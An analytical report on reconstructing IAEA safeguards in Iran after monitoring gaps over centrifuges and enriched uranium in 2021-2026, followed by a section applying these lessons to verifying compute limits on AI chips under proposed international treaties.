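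Iran Watch has tried to show how large the gap in centrifuge production could be. It compares the advanced centrifuges at Iran's declared sites when monitoring stopped with those there in May 2025, and supposes that Iran secretly made another 10%:

| Model | February 2021 | May 2025 | Added | 10% of the added machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-2m | 690 | 7,060 | 6,370 | 637 |
| IR-4 | 300 | 4,321 | 4,021 | 402 |
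| IR-6 | 302 | 3,256 | 2,954 | 295 |
| Total | 1,292 | 14,637 | 13,345 | 1,334 |

Iran connects these models in cascades of about 174 machines. The 1,334 would fill six complete cascades, each of a single model, with some left over. One of the secret plants Iran Watch considers is that size and would fit in the area of two and a half basketball courts. The plant would need more than four years to make fuel for five weapons from natural uranium, but only about 45 days from uranium already enriched to 60%, which Iran had in quantity by 2025. Neither figure includes the time to build the plant.

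The 10% is an assumption, and the result is proportional to it. The result also depends on when the count ends, so the next table gives results for earlier dates. These use the totals of installed advanced machines in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of May 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2024) and its corresponding analyses for August 2024 and February 2025. The numbers of hidden machines are rounded to the nearest ten.

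| Gap from February 2021 to | Machines added | Hidden at 5% | Hidden at 10% | Hidden at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | about 6,100 | 310 | 610 | 1,530 |
| August 2024 | about 9,300 | 470 | 930 | 2,330 |
| February 2025 | about 12,100 | 600 | 1,210 | 3,020 |
| May 2025 | 13,345 | 670 | 1,330 | 3,340 |

At 25%, Iran would have more hidden machines than the roughly 3,000 that its plant at Fordow was originally built to hold.

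Between May 2024 and May 2025 the gap grew by less than a third, but the estimated number of hidden machines, assuming 10% were hidden, more than doubled because the method uses installation as a measure of production. Iran may have made many of the newly installed machines earlier and stored them, in which case the May 2024 estimate was too low. Assuming a steady production rate would probably be better. Iran added 13,345 machines in 51 months, or about 262 a month, so a hidden 10% would be 26 a month.

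If Iran released all the recordings and they proved genuine and complete, the time without any pictures of the known workshops would shrink to the six months at Karaj and the eleven months after June 2022. At a steady rate of 26 machines a month, that is about 440 hidden machines instead of 1,334. This estimate is favourable because it assumes that the cameras reinstalled in 2023 covered all production and that Iran had no secret workshop.

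A steady production rate may also explain why the IAEA set a limit of three to four weeks in June 2022, though the agency doesn't give its reasons. Even if Iran had hidden its whole output for four weeks, it would have had about 240 centrifuges, enough for one full cascade and part of another, whereas eleven months of output would fill 16 cascades.

Upper limits on centrifuge production based on Iran's known capacity are not much help. In *Video Walk Through of Iran’s New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center* (2022), the Institute for Science and International Security estimated from Iranian footage that one site could assemble "a few to several hundred centrifuges a year". Iran later installed over 3,000 a year on average. Either the site expanded or other sites did much of the assembly, and the 2022 estimate would have been far too low as a limit for the whole country.

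Broken machines create a further difficulty, because replacing them requires new centrifuges without increasing the installed total. In a little over three months before February 2021, Iran replaced 97 of its 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz, or nearly 2%. If advanced machines fail half as often and Iran had an average of 5,000 installed over the following four years, it would have needed around 700 replacements. Even an honest operator would therefore be expected to produce more machines than it installed. Because a dishonest operator could report hidden machines as broken, inspectors would have to ask for the wreckage to check such a claim.

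### Building a new baseline

A new baseline would start with a declaration. Schiff argues that Iran should have to disclose what it has produced, assembled and moved since February 2021, and the locations of surviving centrifuges and any undeclared enrichment plants. Even an imperfect declaration would give inspectors figures to test, and if it were false, Iran would have to keep its later statements consistent with it.

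The IAEA would confirm that its own recordings were genuine and complete, then compare the declaration with them and with Iranian production records. The recordings may not have survived, however. Inspectors left those from the Tehran Research Centre and the Esfahan workshops stored on site, and the June 2025 air strikes targeted both sites.

Purchase records offer a partly independent check, because a supplier may have its own copy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each rotor contains 1 kg of carbon fibre, that Iran bought 16 tonnes, and that it declares 13,345 rotors. About 17% of the fibre would then have been wasted or left over. If the workshops lost only 8%, they could have made 1,375 more rotors than declared, about as many as in the Iran Watch estimate. Inspectors would need to know the rate of waste quite accurately, and the records would not include smuggled fibre.

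With access to the workshops, inspectors could help establish that rate by examining the production machines, any counters or logs from them, and the scrap. But the strikes destroyed two buildings at Karaj, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) notes that the site was hit again in 2026.

Interviews with engineers and managers might fill some gaps in the records, especially if inspectors could question people separately and compare their accounts. But some of those people are dead, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Post Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* reports that many of the scientists killed had worked in the centrifuge programme or for a military research organisation. Schiff adds that Iran probably kept knowledge of the programme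 within small groups to prevent leaks, so a few deaths could leave nobody who remembers one part of it. Even if Iran's government cooperated fully, it might be unable to reconstruct everything it had done.

This makes a failure to answer harder to interpret. If Iran said that the only manager who knew about a batch of 500 rotors was dead and the records had burned, that could well be true, but a government hiding the rotors would say the same thing. Inspectors would have no good way to tell the difference unless the rotors turned up.

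The last step would be to count and tag every rotor, every set of bellows and the equipment that makes them. The count would have to include the wreckage at the enrichment plants. Iran Watch estimates that 3,930 advanced centrifuges there were installed but not running in May 2025, and that some may still be usable. If someone has removed them, they could equip a secret plant even if no centrifuges were made in secret.

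Random sampling, which greatly reduced the work for North Korea's fuel rods, is much less useful for Iran's centrifuges. Inspectors could sample Iran's list to check that the parts on it exist, but the sample can't include a rotor that Iran left off the list. To look for omitted rotors, inspectors would need access to other places, including undeclared ones, under an additional protocol or something stronger.

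Tags would be most useful once Iran had declared its full stock of rotors and inspectors had tagged them. Any untagged rotor found in the country would then be strong evidence that the declaration was false or that Iran had since made rotors in secret. Without tags, Iran could say that the rotor was an old one it had forgotten to count.

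## Iran's enriched uranium since June 2025

Until Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, inspectors had a very good total for Iran's enriched uranium, though they had no reliable total for the centrifuges it had made after February 2021. Since then, they have not been able to verify the most sensitive part of the uranium stock, about 440 kg enriched up to 60%.

### The last baseline

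The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to its board dated 4 June, puts Iran's total stock of enriched uranium at 9,874.9 kg on the day the bombing began. All but 834.4 kg of this was in the form of uranium hexafluoride, which is a gas in a centrifuge and a solid in a storage cylinder at room temperature.

| Enrichment | Uranium in hexafluoride | Uranium-235, at most | Significant quantities, at most |
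|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 47.8 kg | 0.6 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301.2 kg | 4.0 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 36.8 kg | 1.5 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 264.5 kg | 10.6 |

The last two columns are upper limits because the IAEA gives only the highest enrichment in each group. The third row also depends on the IAEA's definition of highly enriched uranium as 20% or above. Just below 20%, the same material would be only half a significant quantity.

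The 60% uranium was less than a twentieth of the stock by weight but accounted for most of the significant quantities. At this enrichment, one significant quantity is about 42 kg of uranium. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* gives the usual summary that the stock would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg. The IAEA estimated the other 8 kg from information Iran had provided and the plants' past operating records. If Iran never produced those 8 kg, the baseline is too high by about a fifth of a significant quantity, which is small compared with the uncertainty about North Korea's plutonium.

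### The strikes and the Cairo agreement

The IAEA stopped its verification work in Iran when the attacks began. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the attacks ended on 24 June. By the end of June the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. It assesses that the attacks affected seven facilities containing nuclear material: the Fordow enrichment plant, two enrichment plants at Natanz, and four conversion and fuel plants at Isfahan.

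Rauf (2025), a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, writes in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* that as the strikes began, Iran told the agency it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials and would explain them in due time. The measures may have included moving uranium. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

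IAEA head Rafael Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on 9 September 2025 that set out procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared facilities and nuclear material. World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation* quotes Grossi as saying it also provided for reports on the attacked facilities and the material in them. Rauf notes that the agreement gave no timetable for those reports.

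The agreement lasted ten weeks. UN sanctions on Iran returned on 28 September at the request of France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that Iran said it would suspend the agreement in response. On 20 November the IAEA's board passed a resolution on Iran, and Iran told Grossi the same day that it considered the agreement terminated.

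By mid-February 2026, inspectors had returned to every declared facility that the strikes had missed, except a power plant that was in the early stages of construction and held no nuclear material. IAEA records list ten inspections in October and November 2025 alone, seven of them in Tehran, although Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes the Bushehr nuclear power plant as the only facility inspected since June 2025. None of these visits was to a bombed site, so inspectors learned nothing from them about the missing 60% enriched uranium.

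### A second war and a lapsed memorandum

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its verification work once more. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors returned to Bushehr on 1–3 June but to no other declared facility.

On 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a 14-point memorandum of understanding that allowed 60 days to negotiate a final deal. A week later Grossi was hopeful about inspections, according to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026). Strikes resumed at the end of the month after disputes over the Strait of Hormuz, and on 8 July President Donald Trump called the memorandum "over", according to Ammon News' *US-Iran 60-day deadline for wider deal expires* (2026).

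The memorandum's 60 days ran out in mid-August. MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026) reports that neither side announced an extension. The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks hit impasse as MoU's 60-day deadline expires* cites a Saudi television report that the two countries had agreed to extend a ceasefire. Even if they had, the extension did not help the inspectors. In September, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States complained that Iran had given the IAEA no information about its declared facilities and material in the previous three months (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026).

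Little had changed by the board's meeting on 19 November 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Grossi told the board that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr. By then, 17 months had passed since the bombing began, far beyond the IAEA's one-month goal for highly enriched uranium.

### What the IAEA can and cannot verify

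The IAEA's report of June 2026 gives these positions:

| Subject | IAEA position |
|---|---|
| Bushehr | Inspected on 1–3 June |
| Enriched uranium | No information on its current size, composition or whereabouts |
| Enrichment | Cannot verify whether Iran has suspended it |
| Reprocessing | Cannot confirm whether any is going on at three laboratories and facilities |
| Heavy water projects | Cannot verify whether work has stopped, though images show severe damage to the production plant |
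| Centrifuges | No information on the current number or on manufacturing |
| Undeclared material and activities | No credible assurance unless Iran applies its additional protocol |

The IAEA could verify less in June than in February. In its February report, it said it could not verify the size of the uranium stock "at the affected facilities", but in June it dropped that qualification. In February it could also still confirm that two facilities in Tehran had not been reprocessing as of late December. By June that information was out of date, although no one had bombed either facility the previous year.

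None of these positions is a finding of diversion. The closest is a board resolution of 10 June 2026, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which repeats that the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" and notes that the agency could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about the declared uranium it had failed to verify. A finding of diversion would need positive evidence, such as Iranian cylinders found in a secret workshop.

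The board had used the same words about diversion on 12 June 2025, the day before the first strikes. Inspectors still had access to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow then, and the complaint concerned undeclared material and activities elsewhere. On 9 September 2026 the board decided to report Iran to the UN Security Council, its first such step in 20 years. That decision was also about the older dispute. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the grounds as Iran's failure to cooperate over uranium traces at undeclared sites, so the referral was not a judgment about the 440.9 kg.

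Moving the uranium would not in itself be diversion. A government expecting air strikes has an obvious reason to move its most valuable material, and the material could still be for peaceful use. But Iran has not told the inspectors whether it moved the uranium, and a government taking uranium for a weapon would also keep quiet.

### Vehicles at the Isfahan tunnels

Iran kept some of its uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Schiff estimates that the complex probably held over 200 kg of the 60% material. In June 2025, according to Schiff, the United States struck only the tunnel entrances, with cruise missiles, reportedly because its heaviest bomb could not reach the lower levels. The cylinders inside may therefore have survived. In March 2026 Grossi suggested that most of the 60% uranium was still beneath Isfahan and Natanz, but he thought it logical to presume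 that Iran had moved some before the strikes.

On 6 February 2026, the IAEA told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around an entrance to the complex, and asked to inspect the tunnels as soon as possible. The images show roughly when there was activity at the entrance, but they cannot show whether the vehicles were clearing rubble, strengthening the entrance, bringing equipment in or taking uranium out.

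The amount of traffic is weak evidence of whether the uranium was moved, because the cylinders are small. Rauf describes them as about 1 metre long and 12 cm across, and calculates that the whole stock of 60% enriched uranium could fit in as few as 16. The hexafluoride in them would weigh about 650 kg, so a single lorry could carry it. Schiff reports that some analysts took June 2025 images of convoys moving blue barrels from Isfahan as evidence that Iran had moved enriched uranium, but warns that images alone cannot establish what was in the barrels or where they went.

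Images are more useful when they show no change. If rubble blocked every entrance and images showed it undisturbed, it would work somewhat like a seal, and whatever was inside before the strikes would probably still be there. This would require knowing every entrance and having images frequent enough to rule out digging and refilling in between. Undisturbed rubble would also not show whether Iran had removed anything before the first strike. Regular traffic at an entrance makes the argument much weaker, at least for the tunnels behind it.

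### An enrichment plant at an unknown location

On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day but cancelled when the bombing began. Iran said in February 2026 that the plant had been attacked. The IAEA has offered to start by examining the plant's design documents in Tehran, without visiting the site, but Iran has not arranged this.

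In November 2026, the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in the tunnel complex, though one senior diplomat said its location was unknown.

Because inspectors don't know where the plant is, they can't check satellite images of it for damage or new activity, or test Iran's statement about the attacks. If the plant is in the tunnels, it may be next to the uranium it would need. It could equally be a hall with no centrifuges installed.

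Even a small enrichment plant would matter, because enriching uranium to 60% is most of the work of making it weapon-grade. By the standard formula, turning 60% uranium into one significant quantity at 90% takes about 62 separative work units if the leftover uranium is still 20% enriched. Starting from natural uranium takes about 5,400. The centrifuges in the North Korean hall shown to Hecker in 2010 had a claimed capacity of four units a year each. At that rate, one cascade of 174 centrifuges could do 62 units of work in about 33 days.

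That figure does not include the time to install and test the cascade. Schiff estimates that a plant with enough of Iran's advanced centrifuges could in theory process all the remaining 60% uranium in under a month, but expects a hurried wartime effort to take longer. Schiff also points to Pickaxe Mountain, a suspected enrichment plant deeper than Fordow. It has been under construction since 2020, and the IAEA has never inspected it.

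### Re-verification, from a report to a balance

Re-verification would have to start with a report from Iran. Its safeguards agreement requires one "without delay" after any incident that may have led to a loss of nuclear material, and in the summer of 2025 the IAEA asked for one covering highly enriched and low-enriched uranium. The report should give the location, quantity and chemical form of the uranium at each level of enrichment, so that inspectors know where to look first.

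Inspectors would next need safe access. Rauf lists unexploded bombs and the chemical and radiological hazards of scattered uranium compounds. Uranium hexafluoride that leaks from a cylinder reacts with moisture in the air to produce highly toxic hydrogen fluoride. The four governments said in their September statement that no technical or nuclear safety reason currently prevented inspectors from reaching the bombed facilities. That can be true of the site as a whole even if it would take months to make a collapsed hall safe to work in.

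The cylinders then have to be dug out. Rauf suggests that IAEA teams help Iran's atomic energy organisation recover the material and sort it by composition and enrichment, whereas Schiff proposes that a third country excavate it. In either case, inspectors need to watch from the start, with cameras at every exit and seals on the entrance overnight. If Iran dug alone, it could remove cylinders and report that it had never found them.

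Cylinders in good condition should be fairly easy to identify. According to Rauf, the IAEA has records from late May and early June 2025 with an accurate count of tagged cylinders, grouped by quantity and enrichment. Inspectors can match a cylinder with its original tag to those records, but the tag does not prove that the contents are unchanged.

To establish that, inspectors would weigh each cylinder and measure the enrichment:

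uranium-235 = (full weight − empty weight) × share of uranium × enrichment

Uranium hexafluoride enriched to 60% is about 67.5% uranium by weight, so a cylinder holding 40 kg of it would contain 16.2 kg of uranium-235. If somebody had refilled the cylinder with natural uranium hexafluoride, it would weigh the same but contain only 0.2 kg of uranium-235. Inspectors could detect this difference by measuring gamma rays through the cylinder wall, or more accurately by sending a small sample to a laboratory. Two cylinders of the enriched material would contain more than a significant quantity, so inspectors would do better to measure every cylinder than to rely on random sampling.

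Uranium from burst cylinders is much harder to account for. It would be in dust and on walls, and some of it might have mixed with other uranium at the site. Suppose a pile of debris contains 100 kg of uranium with an average enrichment of 5%. It could all have come from the 5% stock, or it could be 7 kg of 60% uranium mixed with 93 kg of natural uranium, which would also average about 5%. Analysis of individual particles could show that 60% uranium was present, but it would be a poor guide to how much.

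Finally, inspectors have to compare everything they have found with the baseline. A balance for the 60% uranium might look like this, with invented numbers below the first row:

| | Uranium |
|---|---|
| Stock on 13 June 2025 | 440.9 kg |
| Measured in recovered cylinders | 330 kg |
| Estimated in debris | 40 kg |
| In a collapsed tunnel, according to Iran | 55 kg |
| Unaccounted for | 15.9 kg |

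The last figure is well below the 42 kg in a significant quantity only because it counts the 55 kg in the collapsed tunnel, which inspectors have not measured. Without that material, 70.9 kg is missing, or 1.7 significant quantities. The IAEA should not close this balance on Iran's word alone.

Inspectors also have to account for the rest of the stock. If Iran had enriched some of the 60% uranium further, they might find extra uranium at lower enrichment left over from the process. If it had diluted some, the 60% balance would show a shortage even though no uranium had been taken.

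### Buried or destroyed

Schiff warns that the IAEA may struggle to verify an Iranian claim that missing uranium is buried and out of reach, or that the strikes destroyed it. How difficult this would be depends heavily on which claim Iran makes.

Inspectors can dig to check a claim that uranium is buried in a tunnel. If digging is too dangerous, they can monitor the tunnel instead, much as they would monitor a repository for spent fuel. They would not know how much uranium was inside, but they could show that nobody was taking it out. This might be acceptable for years if the tunnel had no hidden exit.

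A claim of destruction is harder to test. Bombs can't destroy uranium, but they can scatter it, and scattered uranium may be impossible to collect. The IAEA would then have to estimate its quantity from samples. Suppose the estimate has a standard deviation of 25%. To rule out the loss of one significant quantity at two standard deviations, the standard deviation can't exceed about 21 kg, so the method works only if less than about 83 kg was scattered. If more was scattered, enough uranium for a weapon could be missing within the margin of error.

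A government that had taken eight cylinders could also burst a ninth in the tunnel and claim that the bombs destroyed all nine. Inspectors would find a shortage, contamination and bomb damage, just as they would if the claim were true. The best check may be to look for the steel remains, since nine burst cylinders should leave nine valves and many fragments, some perhaps with legible tags. But inspectors could do this only if somebody excavated the tunnel, and a second round of bombing or a fire could also have damaged the remains.

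The IAEA (2026) reported on 2 March 2026 that radiation had not risen above the usual background after the new attacks. This does not rule out damage to uranium cylinders underground. Uranium is only weakly radioactive, so a few burst cylinders would not be expected to affect monitors far away.

### How long it would take

Published estimates of the time and money needed to rebuild safeguards tend to be vague, and neither Rauf nor Schiff gives a figure in months or dollars. Rauf says only that rebuilding could take time and careful phasing. Schiff expects reconstructing the monitoring gaps to need a far larger budget than the one before the 2015 nuclear deal.

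Measuring the cylinders would be a small part of the work. Even at half a day for each of 16 cylinders, one team would finish in eight working days. The recount at the looted Iraqi store near Tuwaitha took only just over two weeks. In Iran, nearly all the time would go into clearing explosives, opening tunnels and sampling debris. How long that would take depends on damage that nobody outside Iran has inspected. Rauf puts the IAEA's routine work in Iran before the strikes, when the halls were intact and had power, at more than 1,000 person-days a year.

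### Can a state suspend safeguards after an attack?

Iran argues that the strikes, not its own decisions, stopped the inspections. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports Iranian ambassador Reza Najafi's view that holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect and blames the victim. In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". It has also argued that its safeguards agreement has no wartime provisions and that it was negotiating with the IAEA as a goodwill gesture.

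A full report would also have revealed the location of Iran's highly enriched uranium while the American president was publicly threatening further attacks. The Associated Press reports that Iran complained in November about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the IAEA must keep its information confidential.

The IAEA accepts part of this argument. Grossi has repeatedly said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, and the agency calls the situation unprecedented. But it maintains that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. When Iran wrote that removing the threats would create the conditions for cooperation, Grossi replied that Iran could not make its duty to cooperate conditional on their removal. He also offered to discuss arrangements that took account of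 Iran's security concerns.

Iran is right about how the gap started, since inspectors were in the country and due at the new plant on the day the bombing began. But the IAEA has the better legal case. The safeguards agreement does not mention war, but that does not allow Iran to suspend it, and Iran has said it will stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires it to have such an agreement. The IAEA's work in Ukraine also shows that inspectors can work during a war, though Ukraine wanted them there.

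The security argument is strongest for keeping the location of the 60% uranium secret. It is much weaker for keeping inspectors out of the undamaged facilities in Tehran, which Iran opened to them after the first war but not after the second. It also does little to justify withholding the total amount that survived, which Iran could report without saying where the uranium is.

In November 2026 Iran refused to discuss resuming inspections while the threats continued, but repeated its "firm commitment" to full safeguards once conditions allowed. The IAEA urged it to consider "technical and gradual measures". Iran could, for example, report quantities first and locations later, after agreeing on who would see the locations. Inspectors could not verify a total without locations, but they could compare it with the 440.9 kg, and Iran would have to account for any difference when inspections resumed.

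## Gaps in the monitoring of AI chips

Researchers have proposed several international agreements that would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model, with inspectors monitoring the chips. Some of these proposals are based on the IAEA, and their monitoring would face the same interruptions, from a failed camera to a government that turns inspectors away. Inspectors could weigh Iran's missing uranium if they ever found it, but a gap in the monitoring of AI chips could hide things that nobody can weigh or count afterwards.

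No agreement provides for inspections of AI chips. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports an understanding between the American and Chinese presidents about major military decisions, but neither side has explained how it will work. In September 2026 the United States also proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out controls on chips and that China had not said whether it would accept. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) argues that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can tell that others are complying.

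The proposals differ widely in what they would ban. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Four set a strict limit on training, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP (computer arithmetic operations). The lowest limit is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

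In the examples below, a hypothetical treaty bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP. At one data centre, inspectors have counted 10,000 H100s, AI chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022. They have installed cameras, a power meter, and recorders on the network cables. All of the monitoring equipment then stops working for 30 days.

### Chips, computation and models

The chips are much like the containers in the plutonium store. They are separate items with serial numbers, so returning inspectors can count them, and a chip that somebody has taken elsewhere will be missing from its rack.

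It is harder to establish what the chips computed. Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and when training ends the operator can clear the chips' memory. At Yongbyon, the reactor's graphite held a physical record of the plutonium made there. None of the main proposals relies on a comparable trace in a chip, so inspectors could find all 10,000 chips in place without learning whether the operator had used them that month to train a banned model or answer customers' questions, or had left them idle.

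The trained model is the hardest to account for, because anyone with access can copy the weights and leave the original unchanged. Finding a model where its owner declared it therefore doesn't show whether other copies exist. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the largest open models at about 1 terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about 13 minutes. Ordinary training also saves the weights many times on many chips. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem, because a state that had destroyed every copy might be unable to prove it.

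Copies of a model matter more because running it takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett estimates that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few. He considers a failure to track existing chips difficult to reverse, and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

### How much computation fits in a gap

The computation that a group of chips can do is

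computation = number of chips × speed × utilisation × time

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Chips achieve only a share of that speed, called utilisation, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% utilisation, a plausible figure for a large training run, 10,000 chips do about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, so the gap is just long enough for a banned run.

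Newer chips shorten the time. Nvidia's B200 does about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second at the same precision. The next table compares the two chips against limits from the proposals and thresholds in existing laws, assuming 40% utilisation.

| FLOP | Where the figure appears | 10,000 H100s | 10,000 B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Limit in the MIRI draft treaty | 3 days | 1.3 days |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act, which presumes systemic risk above it | 29 days | 13 days |
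| 10^26 | California's SB 53, which defines frontier models by it | 289 days | 129 days |
| 10^27 | Limit in two other proposals | 7.9 years | 3.5 years |

The two laws impose duties on developers but do not ban training runs above their thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the largest training runs have probably already exceeded 10^26 FLOP, which would put them past both thresholds.

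Under the 10^27 limit, a 30-day gap at this site would be almost harmless. But a data centre with a million H100s could reach that limit in a month, so the size of the site matters as much as the length of the gap.

### When chips keep disappearing

A longer failure could affect the supply of chips rather than one building. Suppose that 1,000 H100s a month go missing between the factory and the registered data centres, and that somebody puts each batch to work immediately. The number of hidden chips grows in proportion to time. The computation they have done grows with the square of time, because every month adds chips and the earlier ones keep running. One chip does about 1.04 × 10^21 FLOP a month, so after n months the total is roughly

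½ × 1,000 × n² × 1.04 × 10^21 FLOP

This comes to 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP after 12 months and 3 × 10^26 FLOP after 24. Doubling the length of the gap doubles the number of missing chips but quadruples the computation. The output of the centrifuges that Iran built unseen would have grown the same way if Iran had started each one as soon as it was built.

The total overstates the computation that could go into one model, since developers rarely train a single model for two years. If the holder of the chips starts a new run every three months, the last run of the second year uses only about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Under this schedule, the computation available for each run grows roughly in proportion to time.

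Better methods have the opposite effect, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from February 2026, concludes that the training computation needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. The table uses threefold and tenfold yearly gains. It gives the last three-month run as the computation needed to match it with the methods available when the gap began.

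| | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Missing chips | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| All computation since the gap began | 7.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Computation in the last three months | 3.3 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 |
| Its equivalent with threefold yearly gains | 7.4 × 10^25 | 4.8 × 10^26 |
| Its equivalent with tenfold yearly gains | 1.8 × 10^26 | 3.9 × 10^27 |

After two years, the uncertainty about methods changes the answer by a factor of eight, more than any plausible error in counting the chips. The real uncertainty is even wider. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds yearly reductions of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but calls its method unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a figure of 60 for catching up with a capability that someone has already reached, which may well be what a hidden project would be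 doing.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites declines of 9 to 900 times a year in the price of using AI at a fixed level of capability, which is faster than most of these estimates. Price is the wrong measure here because, as the paper explains, it also reflects cheaper hardware, pricing decisions and extra training that makes a model cheaper to run.

If researchers elsewhere kept publishing their methods, the hidden project could use them to make some of these gains. For this reason, the MIRI draft would also restrict some AI research.

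### Recounting the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features in the chips, recorders on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If one fails, another may cover the gap. But a government that expelled inspectors could end several of them at once.

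After a gap in monitoring, inspectors can start with the chips. In an early and detailed proposal, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes that inspectors compare the serial numbers burned into chips with an international directory of owners. They would need to check only a sample. With the sampling formula used for the plutonium store, 230 checks among 100,000 chips give a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip if 1,000 are missing. If only ten are missing, inspectors need 20,568 checks for the same chance, but ten chips would take about 80 years to do 10^25 FLOP.

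*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chain of custody that makes the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip. The holder may say the chip broke and was scrapped, which is often true of old hardware. Inspectors could ask for the wreckage, as with Iran's centrifuges. They would also have to check that no serial number had been moved to a dummy, perhaps by having chips run a test calculation at full speed.

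Most of this work could begin now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site inspection as established but invasive. A newer method measures how quickly a chip answers trusted servers at known locations. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within a millisecond puts the chip within 150 km of the server. This could show that a chip stayed in its region while cameras were off, provided nobody had extracted the secret key it uses to sign its replies.

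The main weakness is the baseline inventory. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Smaller firms are probably using most of those for ordinary purposes. If one actor held them all and they matched the H100's performance, they could do about 10^27 FLOP in a month. A treaty would therefore start with some of the trouble that inspectors had in North Korea in 1992, when the country's first declaration covered years that nobody had monitored.

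### Logs committed to in advance

A recount of the chips can't show what they computed, so Shavit would have the chips keep their own record. At random moments, a chip's built-in software takes a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory and computes the snapshot's hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the data. The chip stores the hash or sends it, signed, to a server that the inspectors trust. The developer keeps the training data, settings and regular copies of the weights, and commits to hashes of the data and settings before training begins. The developer then can't invent a harmless history to fit the snapshots, because it doesn't know in advance when they will be taken or what they will contain.

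If the cameras failed but the chips went on logging, inspectors could recover a good deal. Suppose that a run uses a share u of the operator's chips, that each chip saves f snapshots a day on average, and that logging works for t days of the run. To find at least one snapshot with probability p, inspectors need to examine about

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − u(1 − e^(−ft)))

chips. This is a simplified version of Shavit's formula. With one snapshot every ten days on average, and a 30-day run on 10,000 of 100,000 chips, 24 chips are enough for a 90% chance. If logging had worked for only three of the 30 days, inspectors would need 88. If it had failed throughout, no number of chips would help.

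An early snapshot might come from a run that had not yet passed the limit, so Shavit offers this assurance only for runs of at least twice the permitted size.

The number of inspectors a treaty would need looks manageable. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could detect a training run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end, if there were 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. That is fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. With 20.2 million such chips, the same method would need about 470.

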